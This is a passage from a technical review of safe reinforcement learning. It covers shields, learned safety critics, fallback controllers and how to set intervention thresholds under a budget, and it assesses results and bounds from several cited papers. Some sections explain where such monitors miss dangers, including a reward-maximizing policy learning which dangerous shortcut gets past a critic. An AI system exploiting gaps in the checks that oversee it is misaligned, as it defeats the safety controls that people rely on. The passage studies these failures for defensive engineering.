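The risk score assumes that the learned policy behaves as safely as possible after the current action, but nothing makes it do so. The policy can take another risk at the next step, where the score is again computed as if no more risks will follow.

Suppose a policy always has a risk-free action available but prefers one with a 1% chance of a crash. A shield with a threshold of 0.01 on crash probability permits the risky action every time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

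Relative thresholds have the same weakness, as an example from Heck and colleagues shows. An agent passes through three states, and the last one carries an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. In each of the first two, the agent can move on safely or take an action with an extra 10% chance of immediate failure. Each risky action has a risk score of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice the minimum of 0.1, so our rule permits both. Together they bring the risk of the whole run to 27.1%. With 20 such states before the last one, the rule would still never intervene, and an agent that took the risky action every time would fail 89% of the time.

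A crude remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the steps. The risk of a whole run equals the lowest risk achievable from the start plus the average total of extra risk added by the actions. If a run has at most 100 steps and no action may add more than 0.001, the total stays within 0.1 of the minimum. This is safe but stricter than necessary. A policy that needs to take one risk of 0.05 and adds no other risk would trigger an intervention, even though it uses only half of the allowance.

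The shield could instead remember the risks already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* considers this option but advises against it, because such a shield is hard to compute and blocks actions on account of past risks that turned out well. A driver who has survived a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, for example, is in no more danger now than one who never tried it. But a limit on the whole run applies to the total risk the policy takes, so a shield that ignores past risks can enforce it only by being very strict at every step.

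Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if it keeps *every* policy within the permitted risk, and permissive if it never interferes with a policy that was already within it. When the permitted risk is zero, the classical shield has both properties. But they prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both, even with a perfect memory.

The proof needs only five states. Suppose the permitted risk is 50%, and a robot enters the left or right room with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a harmful one that always causes a violation. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one room fails half the time, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield observes only the current room, so when the robot proposes the harmful action, the shield can't determine which kind of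 policy it is following. If the shield blocks the harmful action in the left room, it interferes with a policy that would have taken the harmless action in the right. If it allows the harmful action in the left room, it must block the one in the right to stay within the limit, and so interferes with a policy that would have taken the harmless action in the left.

An intervention budget must therefore allow for some false alarms. A shield that guarantees a nonzero limit on risk must, in some environments, intervene against policies that never needed it.

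Heck and colleagues therefore settle for safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. To approximate such a shield, they start with one that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a log of the agent's behaviour and add each recorded choice as an exception if the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would still stay within the permitted risk. An online version starts without a log and adds exceptions after each episode. Adding them *during* an episode would break the safety guarantee, even though each shield in the sequence is safe.

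They tested these shields in four simulated environments with three kinds of agent and three limits on risk. The following results are for a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states, an agent that ignores safety, and a permitted risk of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0% | 21% |
| Fixed limit on added risk per step | 24% | 100% |
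| Built online | 16% | 54% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

The step-by-step limit never intervened, so the agent exceeded the permitted risk. The shield built from a log used all of the permitted risk and blocked about a third of the actions instead of four fifths. With a permitted risk of 5%, however, it allowed only 26% of actions, barely more than the classical shield. Tolerating some risk may therefore reduce interventions only slightly unless the tolerance is fairly large. The method also needs a lot of data, typically about 40,000 steps, before the share of allowed actions comes close to its maximum.

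*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the policy to assign, alongside each action, a violation budget to every possible next state. This budget is the probability of a violation the policy may still incur from that state. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current budget. In the two-room example, the policy could assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, for an average of 0.5. The shield would then permit the harmful action only in the left room.

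They prove that every policy allowed by this shield is safe and, under some technical conditions, that the shield admits a policy about as good as any safe one. This is compatible with the impossibility proof, which concerns shields that see only the actions proposed along the path the agent actually takes. Here the policy also declares what it will do on other paths. An existing policy trained without such a budget doesn't produce these declarations, so someone has to add them or retrain the policy.

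### When the model is wrong or too large

All these guarantees depend on the model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision but cannot make the drone's vision system recognise a building. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield offers no protection there.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller wins the game once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. This makes sense in the proof, which covers only environments that match the abstraction. But a shield built exactly this way allows every action after a mismatch. It would be better to hand control to a fallback as soon as an observation contradicts the model.

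The other half of the objection is that the model may be too large to solve. Designers can shrink it by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states. Everyday tools handle far fewer. Pranger and Könighofer restrict their tool to small state spaces because it lists every state individually, and the largest model that Heck and colleagues tested has about 87,000 states. Robust and learned shields address the risk that the model is wrong, but both still need a finite model small enough to solve.

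Robust shields allow for errors in the model's probabilities. When the probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate them from samples, put a confidence interval around each estimate, and compute the shield for the worst probabilities within the intervals. More samples narrow the intervals. If an action has led to no crashes in 10 trials, a 95% interval for the crash probability extends to 31%. After 100 trials without a crash it extends to 3.6%, and after 20,000 to about 0.02%. The method's intervals are wider than these because all of them must hold at once.

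Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in two versions each of three environments: a media-streaming task, a grid world with coloured bombs, and the game Pacman. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state and set the overall confidence at 95%. One shield used the exact probabilities, one used the estimates as if they were exact, and two were robust. One robust shield was given the set of possible transitions, and the other was given only the smallest probability that any transition could have. The results were averaged over three training runs, with 15 test episodes for each evaluation.

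Both robust shields met the required level of safety, except in a slippery version of Pacman with few samples, where no robust shield could meet it. The shield that treated its estimates as exact often missed the required level at small and moderate sample sizes, even when it earned a high reward. The robust shields earned lower rewards when data were scarce, but with more data their rewards approached those of the shield with exact probabilities.

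Fifteen episodes are too few to confirm a high level of safety, because 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields, while the experiments are more useful for showing that ignoring uncertainty causes failures. The proof requires that the true probabilities lie within the intervals and that the finite abstraction fits the environment. The experiments also relied on a simulator that could sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. For a model with 87,000 states and four actions, taking 20,000 samples of each action in each state would require about 7 billion samples, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with a real drone.

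*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that needs no prior model of the environment. During training, the program builds an automaton from the learner's experience, merges states that appear to behave alike, and regularly recomputes the shield. Merging lets the shield block an action the learner has never tried if it resembles one that caused trouble elsewhere. The shield treats actions with no such evidence against them as safe, because otherwise the learner could hardly explore.

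Waga and colleagues compared the dynamic shield with unshielded learning and an earlier method on seven benchmarks, with 30 training runs for each combination. It had the fewest episodes with undesired behaviour on every benchmark. In a car-racing game, it reduced them by about 77% compared with unshielded learning. On a small grid with two robots, it reduced them by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623. The final policy there was also worse, staying safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. This is likely because the shield also blocked some harmless actions that resembled dangerous ones, which prevented some useful exploration. The shield added up to about two and a half hours of computation per run.

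This method assumes that the environment behaves deterministically once the agent's action and the environment's own observable action are fixed, so it does not cover hidden random failures. Its safety guarantee also holds only in the limit, after the learner has tried all the actions the shield allows in episodes long enough to reach every state. Shields that predict danger with learned dynamics have a similar problem, because their predictions are least accurate where data is scarce. A learner that starts with no model has to cause at least some accidents before the shield can prevent others, which is acceptable in a racing game but not with a real car.

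## Switching on learned estimates of risk

A robot that steers by camera has too many possible states for a shield to search, but it can still learn from experience which actions tend to end badly. A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores the risk of a proposed action in a given state. The agent switches to the fallback policy when the score exceeds a threshold. This method suits far more systems than a shield does, but the score is an estimate, so the rule can miss dangers and raise false alarms.

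### Training a safety critic

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before training can continue. The critic should therefore need as few spills as possible to learn what leads to them.

Their critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

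$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

Here *c* is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise, and γᵣ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. A violation scores 1 and ends the episode. At any other step, the score is γᵣ times the average score at the next step. The training program uses recorded steps and the network's current estimates to compute the right-hand side, then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. After many passes, a spill raises the scores of the whole series of actions that led to it.

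The discount factor determines how early the critic's score can trigger the fallback. At γᵣ = 1, the score is the probability of a violation at any later time. At γᵣ = 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in 10 steps scores 0.35, and one 20 steps away scores 0.12. Even when a crash is certain, a threshold of 0.3 would not trigger the fallback until 11 steps before it, which is too late for a vehicle that needs 15 steps to stop.

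The score also depends on what the agent does after the proposed action. Probabilistic shields score an action as if the agent then behaves as safely as possible, so they can permit a 1% risk at every step. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead train the critic on the behaviour of the whole system, including the interventions. With γᵣ = 1 and no interventions, a policy that took a 1% risk at each of 100 steps would score 63% at the start. But the correct scores change whenever the learned policy, the fallback or the threshold changes, so the critic has to keep learning.

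### Recovery RL

Recovery RL uses this critic to switch between a learned policy and a fallback that is also learned:

1. Engineers collect examples of violations before the robot starts its task. They can stage a few under supervision or reuse data from other tasks, and the examples need not show the task done well.
2. The program trains the critic and the fallback on these examples. The fallback learns to choose actions with low risk scores.
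3. During the task, the learned policy proposes an action. If the risk score is above the threshold, the fallback acts instead.
4. The program updates the learned policy, the critic and the fallback after each step.

Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that this protects the agent if the critic is correct and the fallback lowers the risk. Both conditions depend on the critic, because the fallback learns from the same critic that triggers it. If the critic wrongly rates squeezing past the carton on the left as low-risk, the switching rule will permit that move and the fallback may choose it too.

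After an intervention, the program credits the result to the action the learned policy *proposed*. Thananjeyan and colleagues do this because the policy would otherwise never learn what its proposal leads to, and might keep repeating it. However, as with a post-posed shield that assigns credit the same way, this does little to discourage the policy from proposing actions that trigger interventions, so the intervention rate can stay high.

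They tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a real robot that avoided obstacles using an overhead camera. They report that it traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the robot. The five competing methods each trained one policy for both performance and safety, so the results support using a separate policy for each. The ratio of successes to violations is a poor measure of how often the method intervenes, since it could be good at almost any intervention rate.

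### Comparing the proposed action with the fallback's

A fixed risk threshold can trigger interventions that achieve little. Suppose a skidding car has a 30% chance of crashing if the fallback takes over now and a 32% chance if the learned policy acts first. A 10% threshold would trigger an intervention that reduces the risk by only two percentage points.

SAILR, the method from Wagener and colleagues that requires a fallback to be safe only from the start state, uses the difference between the two risks:

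$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated probability of a violation if the agent takes action *a* and then follows the fallback μ. *Q*(*s*, μ) is the same estimate with the fallback acting immediately. SAILR intervenes when the difference *A*, called the advantage, exceeds a threshold η. The following examples compare a fixed threshold of 0.1 with SAILR's rule at η = 0.05:

| Fallback's risk | Proposed action's risk | Fixed threshold | SAILR |
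|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | Allow | Allow |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | Allow | Intervene |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | Intervene | Allow |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Intervene | Intervene |

The top row also shows an improvement over shields that allow actions with up to twice the lowest risk. These shields block every risky action when a risk-free one exists.

SAILR trains the learned policy on a substitute problem in which an intervention ends the episode with a penalty. In the real environment the fallback takes over, but the training record ends there, with the proposed action, a reward of −1 and no later reward. A real violation brings zero reward from then on, so the policy gets less reward for proposing a blocked action than for crashing. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve the substitute problem without a separate safety constraint.

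The substitute problem produces safe policies only if the switching rule permits at least one action in every state. Otherwise, the best policy may be one that triggers an intervention. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the rule blocks every action, while another path gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first path has a return of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 after the discounted penalty for the intervention. The best policy therefore takes that path, and will commit a violation once the fallback is removed. SAILR avoids this problem because its rule always permits the action with the lowest estimated risk.

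### SAILR's two bounds

Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the trained policy's performance and another on its safety. Both apply to the policy running alone after training, with the fallback removed. The performance bound is

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the best policy's return minus the trained policy's return. *P* is the discounted probability that the switching rule would ever override the best policy, and ε is the training error, the gap between the trained policy's return and the best possible return in the substitute problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, as before, the trained policy loses up to 2 of a possible 100 in return when *P* is 1% and up to 20 when *P* is 10%, plus the training error in each case. The proof gives a factor of 101 where the stated bound has 200, so these losses are at most 1.01 and 10.1 before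 adding the training error.

The loss arises, for example, when the best route goes through a narrow gap where the rule always intervenes, so the learner learns a longer one. A better fallback can reduce this loss. Wagener and colleagues show that, among the safest possible rules, the one that uses the safest possible fallback and its true risks restricts the learner's exploration least.

The safety bound, without a cap that matters only when the bound is already useless, is

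$$F^{\hat\pi} \le F_0 + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

*F* on the left is the trained policy's discounted probability of a violation, and *F*₀ is the estimate of that probability for the fallback from the start state. The slack σ is the largest amount by which a risk estimate may fall below the average estimate one step later. So the trained policy is about as safe as the fallback if the risk estimates are accurate, the threshold is close to zero and training has almost succeeded.

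These conditions are very demanding. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies σ and η by 100, so a threshold of 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the permitted failure probability and a threshold of 0.01 makes the guarantee empty. Risk estimates that are wrong by up to 0.001 can add another 20 points. The safety bound also adds the training error, which is measured in units of return, to a probability, so an error of 1 makes the guarantee empty even though it is 1% of the largest possible return.

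A larger penalty reduces the effect of training error on the safety bound. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cuts the added term from ε to ε/10, and increases the factor in the performance bound only from 101 to 110. But Wagener and colleagues warn that very large penalties can make learning unstable.

### SAILR's experiments

Wagener and colleagues first tested SAILR on a simulated robot that earned reward for moving fast around a circle of radius 5 but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The fallback policy braked the robot to a halt. One version of SAILR estimated risk with neural networks, another with a correct model of the robot, and a third with a model that gave the robot half its true mass. All three versions had higher returns, safer final policies and fewer violations in training than three constrained learning methods.

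In the other task, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the constrained methods, and a return comparable to that of one of them, constrained policy optimization. A version of the switching rule that predicted the height just one step ahead had no violations in training, but the policy it produced was consistently unsafe on its own. The versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe policies. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step rule sometimes left the learner without any permitted action, which is the problem of the rewarding path described above.

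The results are good evidence for the method but not for the safety bound. The neural-network version used a threshold of η = 0.08, and the versions that planned ahead used η = 0.2. At γ = 0.99, these thresholds add 8 and 20 to the bound on a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The safety in these experiments must have come from the details of the tasks and the switching rules, and designers should test for safety again in any new system.

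### Switching on expected reward

Many learning algorithms already train a critic that estimates future *reward*. CALF-Wrapper, from Malaniya and colleagues, uses this critic to combine a finished learned policy with a fallback that reliably reaches a goal. It needs no safety critic and no further training, but it protects only the goal and does not prevent violations along the way. The rule works as follows:

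1. The program stores the critic's value for the start state as a benchmark.
2. If the value of the current state exceeds the benchmark by at least a margin ν, the learned policy acts and the benchmark rises to the new value.
3. Otherwise the fallback acts, except that the program still accepts the learned policy's action at random with probability *p*λᵗ at step *t*.
4. The fallback always acts once the system is in the goal region.

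Random acceptance sometimes lets the learned policy act even when the critic's value dips. Because λ is less than 1, the probability of random acceptance shrinks over time. With *p* = 1 and λ = 0.95, it is 60% after 10 steps and 0.6% after 100, and the expected number of random acceptances is at most 20, however long the episode lasts. The benchmark can also rise only a finite number of times, because the program caps the critic's value. Eventually only the fallback acts, so the system reaches the goal with at least the probability that the fallback guarantees.

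"Eventually" may be far beyond the end of an episode. In one pendulum-balancing task, the margin was about 0.0155 and the cap was 0. A benchmark starting at −300 could rise more than 19,000 times before reaching the cap, but an episode has only 200 steps.

Malaniya and colleagues compared the wrapper with PPO-Lagrangian and TD3-Lagrangian. These methods train a single policy to limit the probability of missing the goal, using a Lagrange multiplier, a price on failures that rises while the policy exceeds the limit. The comparison used weak, middling and strong policies from different points in training, with 100 trials each. The wrapper's results below are for its "Guarded" setting, which aims for random acceptance on about 10% of steps:

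| Task | Goal reached, Lagrangian method (weak / middling / strong) | Goal reached, wrapper | Wrapper's intervention rate (weak / middling / strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0% / 70% / 100% | Always 100% | 90% / 85% / 85% |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 97% / 96% / 100% | Always 100% | 83% / 83% / 85% |
| Underwater vehicle | 1% / 100% / 100% | Always 100% | 83% / 82% / 83% |
| Treasure-collecting robot | 79% / 95% / 99% | Always 100% | 61% / 56% / 56% |

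The wrapper's perfect record is less impressive because the fallback alone also reached the goal in every trial. With strong policies, the wrapper earned more reward than the fallback in all four tasks, and it also earned more than the Lagrangian methods. On the pendulum, the average return was −203 for the wrapper, −274 for PPO-Lagrangian and −373 for the fallback. With a weak policy, the wrapper could do much worse than the fallback alone. Its return with the underwater vehicle was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback.

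The wrapper's intervention rates are high, and lowering them can be risky. With the strong policy for the treasure-collecting robot, more random acceptance reduced the intervention rate from 44% to 28%, but the share of trials that reached the goal fell from 98% to 6%. The average return stayed at about 34, so a designer who monitored only return and interventions would have thought this was an improvement.

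Malaniya and colleagues also added random noise to the critic. The system reached the goal in every trial, even when the noise was 200 times the margin ν. This test is weaker than it sounds, because on the pendulum that noise is only about 3 units, while typical returns were around −200. But the proof supports their broader point that errors in this critic affect performance much more than they affect whether the system eventually reaches the goal.

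### Learning the dynamics

A program can learn a model of how the system moves instead of learning a risk score directly. It then predicts the result of the proposed action and checks whether that result is safe. The prediction needs a safety margin because the model will sometimes be wrong, and two recent methods calculate this margin differently.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that are not given their mass, friction and other physical properties, which change between episodes. The paper's model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance. After a few steps in a new episode, the program can fit the weights to the latest observations, so the model adapts without retraining.

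When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the learned policy and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard and chooses at random among the best of the actions that still look safe. If none looks safe, it takes the one with the highest safety score. The shield has no separate fallback policy, so it can choose an emergency stop only if the learned policy's samples include one.

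The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 99 past errors and a 2% failure rate, the bound is the 98th smallest error. If the order of the errors carries no information, the next one stays within the bound at least 98% of the time. The order matters when the friction changes, so Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors arrive.

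*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the braking test from earlier with a learned model in place of the equation. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a variance for each prediction. It assumes that similar states and actions have similar results, so its predictions become less certain farther from the data. The program predicts one step of the learned policy followed by several steps of the fallback, and tracks how the uncertainty grows. It permits the learned policy's action only if the fallback would very probably bring the system back to a set of states where it can remain safely.

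| | Adaptive shielding | Recovery-based shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | About a million recorded steps and a way to measure distance from hazards | A linear fallback, a set of states it never leaves, smooth dynamics, and known limits on disturbances |
| Replacement for a rejected action | Another action sampled from the learned policy | The fallback's action |
| Typical look-ahead | One or two steps | Long enough for the fallback to return to its safe set |
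| What the theorem limits | Long-run share of steps with a violation | Probability of any violation during a run |

Kwon and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker than Goodall and Belardinelli's. It bounds the share of steps with a violation by δ + *e*(1 − δ), where δ is the failure rate of the prediction bound and *e* accounts for steps at which the shield cannot find a safe action. With Kwon and colleagues' setting of δ = 2% and *e* = 0, this permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If *e* is 5%, it permits 69. Goodall and Belardinelli bound the chance of any violation and divide it among the steps, so a limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.001% at each step. Their guarantee requires much more knowledge, however. The dynamics may be unknown, but the designer must already have a fallback that provably stays within a safe set.

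Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each. They compared their full method, which also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, with six others that received the true physical properties as inputs. Their method had low violation rates and competitive returns, including in tests with more obstacles and with physical properties outside the training range. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, but some of the checked actions would have passed, so the intervention rate was probably lower. The results are averages over only three training runs.

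Goodall and Belardinelli report that recovery-based shielding had no violations and earned higher rewards than several other safe learning methods on a set of continuous control tasks. The learned policy trains on simulated experience from the Gaussian process model, so it can explore dangerous actions without executing them. This should reduce the loss of experience that interventions usually cause. Recovery-based shielding seems the better choice for a well-understood machine with a reliable fallback. Adaptive shielding is more useful when physical properties change often and occasional violations are tolerable.

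### Errors in rarely visited states

A critic's estimates are least reliable in states where it has little data. Suppose the threshold is 3% and a program estimates an action's risk as the fraction of tries that caused a violation. After 10 tries, an action with a true risk of 5% has a 60% chance of having caused no violations, in which case its estimated risk is zero and the rule does not flag it. An action with an acceptable true risk of 1% has a 10% chance of having caused at least one violation, which raises its estimate to at least 10% and causes a false alarm. After 1,000 tries, both errors have a probability below 1%. Neural networks also learn from similar states, which helps if the states really are similar but can spread errors if they are not.

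Missed dangers are also easier for the critic to correct than false alarms. When the critic misses a danger, the agent executes the action, and any resulting violation becomes training data. When it raises a false alarm, the fallback acts instead, so the critic gets no data on what the blocked action would have done. False alarms can therefore persist throughout training unless data from similar actions corrects them. An effective switching rule makes this worse because it keeps the agent away from states near the threshold, where more data would be most useful.

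The learned policy can also make missed dangers more common than the critic's average error suggests. If the critic correctly blocks 19 of 20 dangerous shortcuts, a policy that chose among them at random would get through 5% of the time. A policy trained to maximize reward will learn which one works and take it whenever it can. Designers should therefore test the critic on actions the trained policy proposes, not only on a random sample.

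Overestimating risk causes false alarms under a fixed threshold. SAILR instead compares the proposed action's risk with the fallback's, so if it overestimates the fallback's risk, it may fail to intervene when the proposed action is dangerous. Suppose the proposed action has a true risk of 20%, the fallback has 2%, and η is 0.05. If the critic overestimates both by 15 points, the difference is still 18 points and SAILR intervenes. If it overestimates only the fallback's risk, the difference is 3 points and SAILR allows the action. The neural-network version of SAILR guards against this by training pairs of networks and using the higher estimate for the proposed action and the lower one for the fallback.

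Wagener and colleagues show how much such errors matter in the experiment with the circling robot. A model that assumes half the robot's true mass predicts half the true stopping distance, for example 1 unit from full speed instead of 2. When the risk estimate counted only actual violations, this model led to repeated violations in training, and the trained policy's return and safety both deteriorated. The neural-network version also failed to combine safe training with a high return. Both versions did much better with a cost that started to rise half a unit before the boundary. This margin covers the braking error up to about 70% of full speed, but it also causes earlier interventions when the model is right.

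Margins based on prediction error can still fail in unfamiliar states. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence where the offline data cover extreme conditions poorly. Their conformal margin is the same for every candidate action at a given step, so an action that leads somewhere unfamiliar gets no extra margin. A 2% failure rate is also an average over all steps. If the robot spends 2% of its time beside hazards, the predictions could be wrong on every one of those steps and still meet that average.

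A Gaussian process gives more uncertain predictions in unfamiliar states, so scarce data should lead to false alarms more often than missed dangers. This depends on the assumption that the dynamics change smoothly. A patch of ice on an otherwise dry road breaks that assumption, and the model could predict normal braking with low uncertainty until the first time the car slides.

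## Setting the switching rule to meet an intervention budget

Designers must choose a threshold before they can use a risk score for switching. If the budget allows interventions on 1% of steps, intervening on the riskiest 1% is often a mistake, because the fallback may be hardly any safer in those situations, as with the skidding car.

### The best rule for independent steps

Suppose that an intervention affects only the current step. Let *h*_L(*s*) be the probability of a violation in state *s* if the learned policy acts, and *h*_F(*s*) the probability if the fallback acts. Intervening then reduces the risk by Δ(*s*) = *h*_L(*s*) − *h*_F(*s*). Designers want as few violations as possible while intervening on at most a share *b* of steps:

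$$\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[h_L(s) - u(s)\,\Delta(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(s)\big] \le b$$

Here *u*(*s*) is the probability of intervening in state *s*. The best rule intervenes where Δ is largest. If a rule intervenes at a step where Δ is 2 percentage points and skips one where it is 11, intervening at the second step instead prevents more violations at the same intervention rate. No such improvement is possible once the rule always intervenes when Δ is above some threshold and never when it is below.

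Take 1,000 steps of driving with a budget of 1%, or 10 interventions:

| Situation | Steps | Learned policy's risk | Fallback's risk | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already skidding on ice | 10 | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| Too fast towards a junction | 10 | 12% | 1% | 11 points |
| Ordinary driving | 980 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

Without interventions, the expected number of violations is 5.18. A threshold on risk uses all 10 interventions on the ice and reduces the total only to 4.98, whereas a threshold on risk *reduction* uses them at the junction and reduces it to 4.08. The two rules agree if the fallback is equally safe everywhere.

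The budget can be enforced with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Adding λ*u*(*s*) to the quantity being minimised penalises each intervention by λ, so the rule should intervene exactly when Δ(*s*) > λ. The multiplier is therefore the threshold, and designers raise it until the intervention rate falls to the budget. In the example, any λ between 2 and 11 points gives 10 interventions. With a budget of 15, λ is exactly 2 points, and the rule must intervene on a randomly chosen half of the icy steps. With a budget of 50, λ is zero, and the rule leaves 30 interventions unused because they would prevent nothing.

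SAILR's threshold η similarly sets the minimum risk reduction that justifies an intervention, although its performance bound concerns lost return and not the number of interventions. If some interventions use more of the budget than others, the rule should compare risk reduction per unit of budget used. An intervention that takes a person ten minutes has to prevent ten times as much harm as one that takes a minute.

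### When one intervention changes later steps

Most interventions also affect what happens next. The rule then has to compare the total cost of each choice, counting later violations and later interventions. It should intervene when

$$\Delta H > \lambda\,(1 + \Delta N)$$

where Δ*H* is the reduction in expected violations over the rest of the run and Δ*N* is the change in the expected number of later interventions. Suppose a small steering correction now saves two corrections later. Then Δ*N* is −2 and the right-hand side is negative, so the correction is worthwhile even if it prevents no violations. If instead the fallback keeps control for 20 steps each time it takes over, Δ*N* is 19, and the switch has to prevent 20 times as much harm as a single-step intervention.

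Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, show the effect of the penalty for each override in a small grid world. An assistant can override the moves of a simulated person, who gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for stepping into water. The assistant overrides only moves that lead into the water when the penalty is high, but also overrides moves to guide the person towards the goal when it is lower.

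The choice of replacement action also affects the number of interventions. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested this in a cruise-control simulation. When the shield chose replacements at random, it intervened 13.5 times on average. Choosing them to minimise interventions lowered this to 11.4 but raised the driving cost by 3.7%. Choosing them to minimise the driving cost lowered that cost by 5.3% but raised interventions to 17.4.

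Both Δ*H* and Δ*N* depend on the switching rule, because they describe what happens later under that rule. Designers can either compute the whole rule at once from a model or adjust the price while the system runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(i_t - b)\big)$$

Here *i* is 1 if the fallback acts at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the price adjusts. With a 1% budget, each intervention raises the price by 0.99α and every other step lowers it by 0.01α, so the price stays level on average only when the fallback acts on 1% of steps.

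### Fixing the price in advance

Avni, Bloem and colleagues (2019), in *Run-time optimization for learned controllers through quantitative games*, propose shields that can alter a learned controller's commands to improve performance, for example when a traffic-light controller trained on even traffic does badly in rush hour. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a shield of this kind with two costs, one for performance and one for interference. The simplest interference cost is 1 for every changed command and 0 otherwise. *TEMPEST* (2021), which presents a tool for computing shields, explains that a program can combine the two costs and minimise their long-run average.

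Suppose performance is measured by waiting time and each intervention carries a penalty of 5 vehicle-minutes. The shield then changes a light when doing so saves more than 5 vehicle-minutes, after allowing for later changes. This sets the penalty but not the intervention rate, so the shield will intervene more often if heavy traffic creates more opportunities to save that much time. To meet a budget, designers would have to compute the shield at several penalties and check the resulting rates, and the penalty they chose would be valid only for the traffic in their model.

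Miller and colleagues use a different pair of prices in their work on optimal runtime assurance, which treats the switching rule itself as something to optimise. A reinforcement-learning program earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it lets the untrusted controller act and nothing when the fallback acts. Entering an unsafe state brings a penalty of

$$p = -\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

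where *r*max is the largest reward for one step and *n* is the number of states. In a deterministic system, a rule that depends only on the current state will cause a violation within *n* steps if it ever causes one. The discounted penalty then outweighs all the reward the rule could collect, so every unsafe rule has a negative total. A safe rule cannot have a negative total. The best rule is therefore safe whenever a safe rule exists, and a negative total for the best rule proves that none does.

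A real vehicle has too many states for this formula, so in the experiments Miller and colleagues replaced *n* with the maximum length of an episode. With their discount factor of 0.995, the penalty is about 424 for an episode of 150 steps and about 1,485 for one of 400. If the environment is random, the formula also divides by the probability of the least likely path. If the smallest transition probability is 10%, this could multiply the penalty for 150 steps by 10¹⁵⁰, making it too large for any learning program to use.

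The experiments involved simulated vehicles and aircraft following a leader. A more aggressive hand-written controller took the place of the learned policy. Miller and colleagues compared their rule with a standard method that predicts every state the aggressive controller could soon reach and switches if any of them is unsafe. Over 100 randomised trials per scenario, the intervention rates were:

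| Scenario | Trained switching rule | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 35% | 81% |
| Vehicle on a curved path | 43% | 93% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 48% | 22% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 11% | 52% |
| Four followers at once | 53% | 46% |

Neither method had a violation in these trials. The trained rule did worse in two scenarios, which Miller and colleagues attribute to training finding a safe rule but not the best one. The proof of safety covers only the best rule, so they had to test networks to find safe ones. A hundred trials without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.6%.

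Adding a reward for staying in position behind the leader raised the intervention rate in the cruise-control scenario from 35% to 94%, presumably because the fallback was better at holding that position. Designers who want few interventions have to reward that directly, and even then they can't choose the rate in advance. A 20% budget would permit the trained rule for the aircraft, but neither rule for the group of four.

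### Setting thresholds from past scores

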